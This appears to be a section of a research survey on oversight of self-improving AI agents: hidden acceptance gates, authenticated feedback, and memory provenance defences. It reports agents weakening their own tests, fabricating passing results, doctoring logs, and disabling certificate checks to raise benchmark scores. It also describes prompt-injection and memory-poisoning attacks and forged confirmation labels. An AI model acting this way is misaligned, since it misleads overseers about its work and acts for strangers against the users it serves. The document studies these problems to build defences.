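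Guo and colleagues tried stricter rules for the self-tests. One let the model strengthen its tests but not weaken them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of the six models tested had lower average scores on Breakout than they did with no rule. A model can make its tests much stricter and still test the wrong conditions.

### A gate that the agent cannot see

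Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. It adds a test from outside the agent, called an audit, which each new version must pass before it replaces the current one. A round works like this:

1. The model submits a new program and new tests.
2. SEAL runs basic validity checks and rejects the submission if it fails them.
3. The model's tests produce a self-score, which SEAL logs but does not use in its decision.
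4. SEAL runs the current program and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those in the final evaluation. Their average scores are b for the current program and c for the new one.
5. SEAL accepts the new version if c ≥ b − δ. The allowance δ is a fixed fraction of b or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. After a rejection, the old program and the old tests both stay in place.
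6. The model learns only whether SEAL accepted or rejected its version.

The allowance keeps SEAL from rejecting a good program because of small random differences in score. It also lets small losses build up, because each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. With an allowance of 10%, a program that lost 10% in each of ten rounds would pass every time and end with about 35% of its original score.

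The table shows hidden scores on Breakout after ten rounds, averaged over three runs. The figure after ± is half the difference between the best run and the worst. For comparison, random play scores 1.7 and a human player scores 30.5.

| Model | Self-score, no gate | Hidden score, no gate | Hidden score, SEAL | Hidden score, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
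| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better on average with SEAL. The gain for any one model is very uncertain, since Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart. On three other games, SEAL improved the hidden score in 9 of 12 model-game combinations, made no difference in two and lowered it slightly in one.

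Guo and colleagues also conclude that keeping the audit scores secret matters. Revealing them lowered the average for five of the six models, but the drop was large only for Doubao and GPT-5.5, and even those drops were smaller than the ± figure for SEAL. A stronger argument for secrecy than these results is that a model that sees its score can work out how close it came and tune the next version to the hidden games, whereas ten accept-or-reject answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

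Some of SEAL's benefit comes from keeping the old version after a bad rewrite. In a comparison of four models on Breakout, with the same number of proposals under each method, the average hidden score was 7.7 with no gate, 15.4 with SEAL, and 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests and also kept the old version after a rejection. But in the main runs, the same self-test gate did worse than no gate for three of the five models that finished in time, so it is much less dependable than SEAL.

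An audit can also pick the wrong version, because it covers only a sample of games. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted a rewrite that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the program stayed at 13.8, still above the 12.2 that DeepSeek reached in the run without a gate.

### How far the agent's own evidence can go

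Guo and colleagues also give a lower limit on the errors of any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a version no worse than the current one, and β the chance that it accepts a worse one. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the new version is no worse, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

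TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The inequality holds because "the gate accepts" is one such event, with probability 1 − α for a good version and β for a bad one. The difference, 1 − α − β, therefore cannot exceed TV.

At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. Suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that good versions pass 95% of the time and bad ones 75%. A gate that accepts every version that passes wrongly rejects 5% of good versions and wrongly accepts 75% of bad ones, for a total of 0.8, the minimum. Making the gate stricter or more lenient lowers one error rate but raises the other. A gate that tossed a coin would have a total of 1, so these tests are only slightly better than no evidence.

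An outside audit can do better if it separates good versions from bad more clearly. If good versions passed it 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, its two error rates would total 0.3. The bound allows for strong self-written tests, because tests that nearly always pass good versions and fail bad ones have a distance near 1. The researchers didn't measure this distance for the Atari agents, but an operator could estimate it by running the agent's tests on versions of known quality.

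### Where self-scoring helps

An agent can write its own tests with little effort and run them after every edit. A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, because a failure indicates a mistake in either the code or the test, while a pass may mean only that both contain the same mistake. SEAL therefore still lets the agent use its tests for debugging, but not to approve a new version.

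Self-scoring can be useful. One improvement the DGM discovered was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. The agent judged its own work at that stage, but the benchmark then scored the result with tests the agent had not written. Self-scoring is also safer when someone else has set what counts as correct. If Ines gives her coding agent a list of dates with the right answers, including 29 February, the agent can add its own tests, but it still has to produce the right answers for her dates.

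Self-improving programs depended on outside judgement long before language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

The outside evidence must come from a trustworthy source. Roesner and Kohno showed this with a set of programming exercises in which every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so only code that turned off certificate checking could pass. Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 added an instruction to turn off the checks to its own guidelines. In both runs, the resulting agent then turned them off in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks, where valid certificates made this unnecessary. Agents that had learned from a clean version of the exercises never turned off the checks.

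Roesner and Kohno also attacked another self-modifying agent, SICA, which has three LLM judges review each proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three approved turning off the checks everywhere because it raised the benchmark score. The poisoned agents still turned off the checks after further learning from the clean exercises, since code without the checks also passed the tests in those exercises.

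## Tying a rating to a person and an interaction

Outside evidence can correct an agent only if the trainer can tell real evidence from forgeries. For ratings, most of the necessary tools are decades old. The protocol below illustrates how they could work together, following the thumbs-up that Ines gave to her coding agent's third reply. It doesn't describe any company's system.

### From the click to the log

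When Ines sets up her editor, her device generates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on the device, and the service stores the public key with her account. The device can use the private key to compute a *signature* on any piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, and forging a signature without the private key should be infeasible.

1. The service sends the agent's reply with a *token*, which here means a long random number and not a fragment of text. It notes which reply the token belongs to, which account received it and when it expires.
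2. The editor computes a *hash* of the reply, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. Ines clicks thumbs-up. Her device signs the hash, the verdict of +1, the token and the time as one message.
4. The service checks the signature against her public key. It then checks that the token belongs to this reply and this account, and that nobody has used it. Finally, it looks up what a rating from her account may change.
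5. If everything passes, the service marks the token as used and adds the record to an append-only log, which accepts new entries and exposes any change to old ones. The trainer learns only from records in the log.

Each check stops a different forgery.

| Forgery | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rating | Someone without Ines's key submits a vote in her name | The signature |
| Altered rating | A program on the network turns her −1 into +1 | The signature, which covers the verdict |
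| Moved rating | Her approval of the third reply counts towards the fourth | The hash and the token |
| Replay | Someone submits her valid record 200 times | The token, which works once |
| Overreach | Her approval becomes a rule for every customer | The permission check |

The hash and the token serve different purposes. Two replies that both read "Done" have the same hash, so only the token distinguishes them. The hash is useful because Ines signed it. Without it, the only record linking the token to the reply would be the service's own, which the service could change later.

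Suppose Ines also approves the fourth reply four minutes after her first vote, but a fault in the editor attaches the old token to that rating.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 3fa9… (third reply) | c207… (fourth reply) |
| Verdict | +1 | +1 |
| Token | 81d4… | 81d4… |
| Time | 14:05 | 14:09 |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Service's note on the token | For 3fa9…, unused | For 3fa9…, used at 14:05 |
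| Result | Enters the log | Rejected |

A service that checked only signatures would have accepted both. It would also have accepted a copied record, since copying a message leaves its signature valid.

The permission check is easiest to enforce when updates go into separate places. The service can let Ines's ratings change her own agent's memory but not a skill file that all customers load. The check is harder to enforce on shared weights, because any rating that reaches the trainer changes the model slightly for everyone. The service can then only limit how many ratings each account contributes, or how heavily they count.

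### Who else could have made the record

A *message authentication code* (MAC) can be used instead of a signature and takes less computation. Ines's device and the service share one secret key. The device combines the key with the message to compute a short tag, and the service repeats the calculation and compares the results. An outsider who changes the message can't compute the matching tag.

The service holds the same key, however, so it could write a rating that Ines never gave and tag it correctly. A MAC is enough for a company that runs both the editor and the trainer and only wants to keep outsiders from tampering. A company that buys ratings from another firm needs signatures, and so does an auditor who wants to know whether an operator invented its users' approval. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, raises the same objection to an earlier scheme in which the software running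 an agent uses MACs to authenticate records of the agent's actions. If the operator's systems are compromised, those records can no longer be trusted.

Figuera's alternative is a signed receipt from whoever received the agent's action. This suits feedback that comes from a program instead of a person, such as a test result or a "success" mark on a task. Suppose the coding agent asks an outside test server to run its tests. The server then makes a receipt as follows:

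1. The agent presents an authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The server runs the tests and writes down the type of call, the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of what went in and came out.
3. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs the result with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
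4. The owner later finds the entry by searching for the hash of the authorization token, then checks the signature and decrypts the record.

The agent holds none of the signing keys. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote out passing results for tests that had never run, and those results would have had no receipts. The invented steps in PoisonedEvolution's task records would also have had no receipts, if they involved a service that issues them.

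Receipts take little computation. With Figuera's software, Sello, a laptop took about 0.45 milliseconds to make a 467-byte receipt and 0.28 to check one, not counting the time to send it to a log. However, services have no reason to provide receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. An operator that owns its test servers could start issuing receipts without waiting for anyone else. Its receipts would protect the trainer from the agent, though an outsider would still have to trust the operator.

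A receipt marked "success" shows only that the service carried out the request. A payment system could truthfully sign receipts for refunds that the customer service agent shouldn't have given. The service could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt.

An agent that makes no call leaves no receipt, so an owner with an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else. Missing receipts can hide a learning agent's failures, as Composer's broken tool calls did. An operator can look for these failures by comparing the number of tasks assigned with the number that produced a receipt.

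### What a log can prove

The logs in these schemes use a Merkle tree. The log hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any old record changes the root. Independent witnesses sign each new root, which makes it hard for the log's operator to show Ines one history and an auditor another.

To prove that one record is in the tree, the log supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Ines's device could check that her thumbs-down entered the log, and she would have evidence if the service had dropped it.

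Figuera distinguishes this from proof that a set of records is complete. If the log holds twenty matching receipts and its operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. The owner can ask for a signed statement that the results are exhaustive, query several independent logs, or download the whole log and search it. A trainer that learns from ratings needs all of them anyway, so it would naturally download the log.

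The log also helps after a key is stolen. Suppose Ines reports on Friday that someone has stolen hers. The thief can still sign a rating and date it Wednesday, when the key was good. Under Figuera's rule, the service ignores the date in the record and uses the time the log accepted it, so it rejects any rating signed with that key that arrives after her report. Ratings the thief submitted before the report still look valid in the log, and someone has to find them by other means.

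### Proving which scorer ran

In OpenClaw-RL, the votes of an LLM judge turn users' messages into rewards, and signatures on the messages do not cover those votes. The judge's server could sign the votes, but an intruder on that server could replace the judge with another program and keep using the signing key.

*Hardware attestation* ties the key to the program. A chip in the server computes a hash of the software as it loads. The software creates a signing key in protected memory, and the chip signs a statement linking the key to the hash, using a secret that the manufacturer built in. The trainer compares the hash with that of the judge it approved and accepts scores only if the two hashes match.

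For an LLM judge, the hash has to cover the prompt as well as the weights. A judge's error rate can vary widely with its prompt, so someone who could edit only the prompt could change many rewards.

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) include evidence of this kind among the checks a system might run before giving a program credentials. They recommend short-lived credentials, so that a program has to pass the checks again at each renewal, but leave the choice of check to each deployment.

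Attestation can't improve the judge's decisions. A judge that accepts a single opening brace as a correct answer would still do so on attested hardware. The judge's inputs also need protection, because the genuine checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave a perfect score to an agent that had doctored the log.

### Keys for the rater and keys for the agent

People often let an agent log in with their own account. In a response to the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) compares this to giving another person your password, and explains that nobody can then tell from the audit logs whether the agent or the account's owner took an action. An agent using Ines's login could therefore approve its own work, and the log would record the approval as hers.

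The draft by Kasselman and colleagues at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta gives each agent its own identifier and credentials. When the agent acts for a user, its access token identifies both. The language model must never have access to the credentials, because a prompt injection could cause it to reveal them. A rating service that followed this scheme could refuse any rating submitted with an agent's credentials.

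This does not stop an agent that operates the user's browser, because it can press any button on the screen. Kasselman and colleagues address a similar problem, in which an agent needs permission for a sensitive action. They say the agent must not treat a confirmation on the local screen as sufficient, and suggest sending a request to an app on the user's phone. The same approach would work for ratings. Ines's signing key could sit on her phone or on a small security key that works only when she touches it. The phone should also display the reply and the verdict. Otherwise, the agent could show her one reply on the computer and have her sign a rating of another.

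Few people will use a phone to approve a routine edit. An operator could accept ordinary clicks when the training is low-stakes and no agent controls the browser, and require approval by phone when a rating might change something that other customers use.

Standards in this area are at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, authenticate them and manage their keys. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its page for *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, shows that a working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version.

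These efforts mostly address what an agent may do rather than what it may learn. The July draft's minimum audit record includes the agent, the user it acted for, the action and the time, but has no field for the user's verdict on the result. A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), comes closest to a feedback record by listing a companion specification for keeping users' confirmations as evidence.

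### Calling back and asking a second person

Keys identify devices, so an operator needs other procedures to be confident about who is using them. One long-standing procedure comes from banks, which may respond to an unusual transfer request by phoning the customer on a number they already have. When a correction would change how an agent treats every customer, the operator could likewise call the person who supposedly suggested it and read the proposed rule back to them. The number must have been on file before the correction arrived, because a thief who controls the account can add a new one.

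A call-back can also catch a mistake the learning system makes with genuine feedback. Ines may have written "use this library here", and a model may have turned that into "always use this library". She would notice the difference if the caller read her the rule word for word, but not if the caller only asked whether she had sent feedback.

Two-person approval makes a single stolen key less useful. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting any one reviewer's key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting two particular keys is

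0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The thefts are often not independent, however. If both reviewers keep their keys on laptops that the same administrator manages, one break-in at the administrator's office could expose both, and the combined risk may be close to that of a single theft.

Several reviewers can also make the same mistake. All three of SICA's LLM judges approved turning off certificate checks because it raised the benchmark score. Two human reviewers who looked only at that score might have made the same decision. A second reviewer helps most if they examine different evidence from the first, such as how the change affects ordinary tasks.

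### The right key and the wrong judge

None of these checks detects an owner who rents out an account along with its key, because ratings from the person renting it have valid signatures. A call-back may not help either, because the owner can confirm whatever the renter asks them to.

A signed rating in a log lets raters prove how they rated, which makes their ratings easier to buy or coerce. Secret ballots make this hard because voters can't prove how they voted. With signed ratings, a vendor could pay for approvals and ask to see the records, or a manager could demand that staff show theirs. The service could weaken this proof by letting raters replace a rating later and showing the replacement only to the trainer, but that would make the log harder for outsiders to audit.

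A more common failure may be that a person lets a model do the rating. Most of the evidence comes from paid surveys. Product users who click thumbs-up have less reason to delegate, but companies also hire people to compare and score model outputs, and those workers have incentives similar to those of survey participants.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It studied 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers donated their ChatGPT histories, which the researchers matched to records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped an answer in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 5% of them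 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats closest to feedback on an agent, but Prolific's optional detector for AI answers examines only open-ended questions. Workers also faced little risk of rejection, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Sehgal and colleagues found that even when the instructions visibly prohibited AI, all 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision had earned payment.

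The 1% figure could be too low because most of these workers also used other AI services whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since the sample included only regular ChatGPT users.

Other platforms look much worse. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They recorded copying and pasting and asked participants whether they had used AI, which together flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each platform had about 50 participants, so the Prolific figure is only four people and very uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

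Xu and Malkin estimate that, even with copy and paste blocked, at least 27.5% of MTurk participants used a language model and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Interface restrictions can reduce the number of AI answers without making people answer honestly.

An agent can also take a whole survey by itself. Westwood built one that gave coherent answers and evaded standard checks (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). To find out how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people they had met in person (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). They kept the five that separated the two groups well. One checked for unnatural typing patterns, and another hid an instruction in transparent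 text that only a machine would read.

Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, not clearly different from the in-person group, and 41% in the MTurk sample. The other five platforms fell between 8.6% and 19.6%. Some of the failures were probably people who pasted text or looked up answers, so these rates are not the share of participants who were agents.

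The suspected AI answers changed the ratings. When asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed a test gave an average score of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing everyone who had failed a test lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, closer to the in-person group's 0.86.

One agent escaped detection every time. Its designer knew all five tests and could practise on them, though the agent did not attempt one of them. Each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. It would therefore lose money on these surveys, but an attacker who wants to change a model doesn't need to profit from them. The attack on Zephyr needed 200 ratings, which would cost about $1,250 at $6.23 each, and a single rating should cost less than a whole survey.

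Choosing who can submit ratings therefore matters at least as much as signing each rating. A link that anyone can use offers almost no protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot-care survey whose researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, most of them apparently written by AI.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers within a pool by their record across many studies, as well as checking individual answers. Removing the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions would have cut the rate of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if the platform could have identified those workers in advance. Tracking a worker's record requires a stable identity, though not necessarily a legal name.

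An operator who pays for human ratings wants to know how people experienced the agent's work, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an AI agent can discuss a shampoo fluently without having used it. A model's rating can still be right, and on a factual question it may be better than a tired worker's. But if the ratings secretly come from a model, they may share the learning agent's blind spots, and the operator will mistake the model's agreement with the agent for independent support.

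### Limiting ratings without names

Authenticated feedback exposes people in ways that a simple count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not. The record links Ines to a particular conversation, which may contain her employer's code or, with a different agent, her medical worries. If she signed the record and her criticism of a product leaks, she can't plausibly claim that someone made it up, as she could with a MAC, because the service could have written a MAC-authenticated record itself. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raises a related concern about what the standards for agents mean for the people the agents act for.

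An operator can reduce the exposure by publishing only hashes in the log and keeping the records private. It can then delete a record when the user asks, leaving only a hash that reveals almost nothing. The operator still knows who said what, and some people will rate less honestly, or not at all, if they know that.

Privacy Pass, a protocol that the IETF standardised in 2024, lets a service limit how often people act while keeping them anonymous. An issuer checks, for example, that a user has an account in good standing, then gives them a fixed number of anonymous tokens. When the user later uses a token elsewhere, the issuer can't tell which user received it. One version relies on a *blind signature*, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it.

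In a toy example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

1. Ines's device picks the token 5 and a random disguise, 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer confirms that Ines has tokens left this week and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves 28, it returns 28.
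3. The device divides by the disguise, 28 ÷ 2 = 14, and now has a signature on 5.
4. To rate a reply, the device sends the pair 5 and 14. The rating server calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. It then records that someone has spent token 5.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the rating server saw only 5 and 14. Other tokens with other disguises would also have produced a 7, so the issuer can't link its numbers to the server's, even if the two share what they saw. Real keys have hundreds of digits, which keeps anyone from working out the secret power.

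The fixed allowance caps each account's votes without identifying anyone. But because nothing connects one person's ratings, an operator that discovers a false rating can't find and remove that person's others, as it could with named accounts. People can also sell tokens they don't need.

A useful rating identifies the reply it applies to, which weakens anonymity because the service knows which account received that reply. The tokens therefore hide Ines only from someone without the service's records, such as an outside company that trains the model. Even that company may recognise her from the text of the conversation. An operator has to choose between linking each rating to one interaction and keeping strong anonymity, or compromise by collecting ratings of broader groups of replies.

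Anonymous tokens also depend on the issuer's first check. If one person can open 40 accounts, they get 40 allowances. *Personhood credentials* aim to close this gap. An issuer, perhaps a government or another trusted body, confirms that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The credential contains a secret number that stays on the person's device. For each service, the device computes

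pseudonym = H(secret, name of service),

where H is a hash function, and supplies a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing it. Ines always gets the same pseudonym at one service, so she can't open a second account there as someone else. At another service she gets a different pseudonym, and the two companies can't link them by comparing pseudonyms.

Pseudonyms preserve some of the benefits of named accounts. An operator can cap the number of ratings from each pseudonym, remove all of a pseudonym's ratings after an attack, and track which raters are reliable. However, a detailed history collects under one pseudonym, and a single revealing conversation could connect the whole history to Ines.

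Relying on issuers also has drawbacks. Some people have no identity documents or can't use the required device, and would lose their say in how the agent develops. A sole issuer could exclude people from many services at once. With several issuers, one person may collect a credential from each, so ten issuers could allow that person up to ten pseudonyms per service. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their lists, but that creates another privacy risk. Issuers must also replace lost credentials without letting people keep using the old ones.

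A personhood credential also doesn't show that a person did the rating. The 21 Prolific workers who made most of the assisted submissions were real people, and each could have held a valid credential. With a cap of five ratings per cycle, each could submit at most five model-generated ratings per cycle as their own, unless they rented credentials from others.

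## Keeping the source attached as feedback is summarised and learned

A signature covers the exact wording of a feedback record, so it no longer helps once a model has paraphrased the record. Many agents routinely use a language model to condense each session into short notes, which they later read instead of the session.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a summary can lose track of its source. In one example, a web page advises resuming a workflow called PM-A011 for future monitor setup. The agent reads the page during another task, and the model that writes its memory stores a "user workflow memory" to resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup. When the user later asks for help with a monitor, the agent finds the note and follows a stranger's workflow as if it were the user's habit. The summary gave the web page's advice the user's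 authority, without anyone forging a record or breaking into the memory.

Feedback can be misattributed in the same way. If a forum post recommends skipping slow tests and Ines's agent records this as "Ines skips slow tests", a learning process would treat the poster's opinion as a correction from Ines.

### How often summaries lose the source

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. The paper tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims gained authority that their source did not have.

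On average, the models left out 74% of the claims from unauthorised sources. They kept 8.2% with the source's limits intact and 17.8% without them, so about two-thirds of the claims that got into memory lost those limits. The researchers then gave such memories directly to agents. With no sign of the source, the agents could not tell when the action was forbidden, and took it in 50.3% of the cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of those where it was allowed. When the memory's wording named the source, they still took the forbidden action in 40.5% of cases.

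The wording of a memory may affect a model's decisions more than its stated source does. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 controlled access to a system, and its memory wrongly described a user, Alice, as an administrator. The agent granted the same requests whether the memory stated this flatly, attributed it to a user or falsely cited a "system of record". It granted none of them when the memory described her as "probably" an administrator, though some other models still granted requests with that wording.

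Memory software tends to remove such hedges, even without an attacker. Kwon tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on sessions that mentioned Alice's promotion but not its later reversal. Both stored the promotion as a plain fact. The agent then wrongly gave her access on 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

A filter that looks for suspicious text will find little in a note like that. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection detectors on the original text, before any summarising. The best detector caught 84% of attacks with telltale signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. One attack of the second kind is a network guide that describes re-entering a password on the attacker's site as standard procedure. Summarising can also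 remove the telltale signs from attacks of the first kind. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a filter for injection phrases did not change the success rate of attacks.

### The least-trusted-source rule

The alternative is to keep the source outside the text, in a label that the model cannot edit. Xu and colleagues' rule for such labels is that a claim q has no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

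authority(q) ≤ the minimum of authority(o), over every source o that supports q.

A claim's trust level can rise only if the platform has recorded the user confirming the claim. This rule applies to each claim separately, which matters when one memory has two sources. For example, Ines's agent might store the note "After each release, Ines opens the error dashboard and emails the log to the support address." Ines mentioned the dashboard in an earlier session, but the support address came from a web page.

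| Claim | Source | Authority | Authority needed to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the dashboard | Ines, in an earlier session | User history | User history | Allowed |
| Email the log to that address | A web page | External | User-confirmed | Refused until she confirms |

If Ines confirms the email, the platform records her approval of that action and that address. The approval does not cover a new address that the page supplies next week.

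A single label for the whole note would have to be "external", which would also block the dashboard. Zhan and colleagues tested an even broader version, labelling each memory by the least trusted source in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did allowed ones.

The rule can also cause problems when two sources make the same claim. If a web page names the same dashboard as Ines, a system that counts both as support would lower her instruction to "external". Anyone could then weaken her instructions by repeating them. Storing the two statements separately avoids this.

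*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) allows a claim's authority to be raised either by asking the user or by agreement between at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company's internal registry and a bank. Two copies of one web page do not count, even if many people have read them.

### A gate that reads labels instead of text

Xu and colleagues built the rule into software called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which they described in July 2026. It has six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. It works in three steps:

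1. When the agent stores a memory, the platform sets the label according to the channel the information came through. The model writes only the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, PPMF finds the memories that supplied its details, such as a file, an account or an address. If several memories might match, it keeps them all and uses the lowest label.
3. PPMF compares that label with the risk of the action. Reading needs only an external source and navigation needs user history. Sending, deleting, buying and changing passwords all need a user's confirmation.

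Content that passes through a trusted tool keeps the label of its original source. For example, if an approved search tool returns a stranger's web page, the result keeps the page's label.

In tests on invented cases, with memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defence. With PPMF, no attacks succeeded and all 12 legitimate actions went through. The gate alone, without reliable labels, also stopped every attack, but it blocked all 12 legitimate actions. In a larger set based on recorded agent runs, none of 629 attacks passed.

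Those zeros follow largely from the design, because every attack relied on outside information without a recorded confirmation, which PPMF rejects for high-risk actions. The tests therefore show mainly that the software applies its rule correctly. Attackers have more to gain from targeting the labels, and Xu and colleagues tried two ways of doing that.

In 42 cases, the outside text contained a fake marker claiming that the user had confirmed the action. Defences that looked for such phrases in the memory either accepted some of the fakes or blocked legitimate actions. PPMF did neither, because it looks for a recorded confirmation and ignores the wording. The researchers also damaged the labels themselves:

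| Damage | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of sources upgraded to user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions marked as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

When a label is missing, PPMF treats the source as unknown, which makes the system less useful but not less safe. Forged labels let attacks through roughly in proportion to the amount of forgery, because nothing behind the gate checks the labels again. The gate would also accept a label that was wrong because of an honest mistake by the platform. The pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found would cause this problem, because they arrive through the user's own input box.

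### What signatures miss and lineage adds

PPMF assumes that the platform can still connect a memory to its sources. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, May 2026) describes a system that records this connection. The system signs every memory, adds it to an append-only log, and keeps a *lineage*, a graph of which earlier entries were in the model's context when it wrote each new one.

The researchers compared signatures alone with the full system on three kinds of attack.

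| Attack | Signatures alone | Signatures and lineage |
|---|---|---|
| An unregistered writer plants a memory | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned record enters through the agent's normal writing process | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises an untrusted document and signs the summary | Succeeds | Blocked |

The signature on the summary is valid because the agent wrote it, but it doesn't show where the agent got the content, which is what matters. In one test, the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and proposed an email based on the summary in the next. The email went out when the system used signatures alone, but the gate refused it when the system also tracked lineage.

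These results come from a scripted test program, so they show whether each mechanism works, not how often an attack would succeed. A small experiment with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was consistent with them. The forbidden action went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Lineage tracking gives each link between entries a weight from 0 to 1 for how much one entry influenced the other, and a warning label passes along the link only if the weight exceeds a threshold. An LLM judge can estimate these weights. Suppose it estimates 0.9 for the first summary of a web page, and the estimate falls by 30% with each further summary. The weights are then 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label passes through four summaries but not the fifth. MemLineage then treats the entry as trusted by default, so an attacker could wait for the agent to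 summarise its own summaries until the label is lost.

Giving every link a weight of 1 keeps the warning attached, provided the system recorded the link. Louck's design likewise lowers the output's label if any input is untrusted, without estimating that input's influence. The drawback is that harmless notes also get warnings if the model had an untrusted page in its context when it wrote them.

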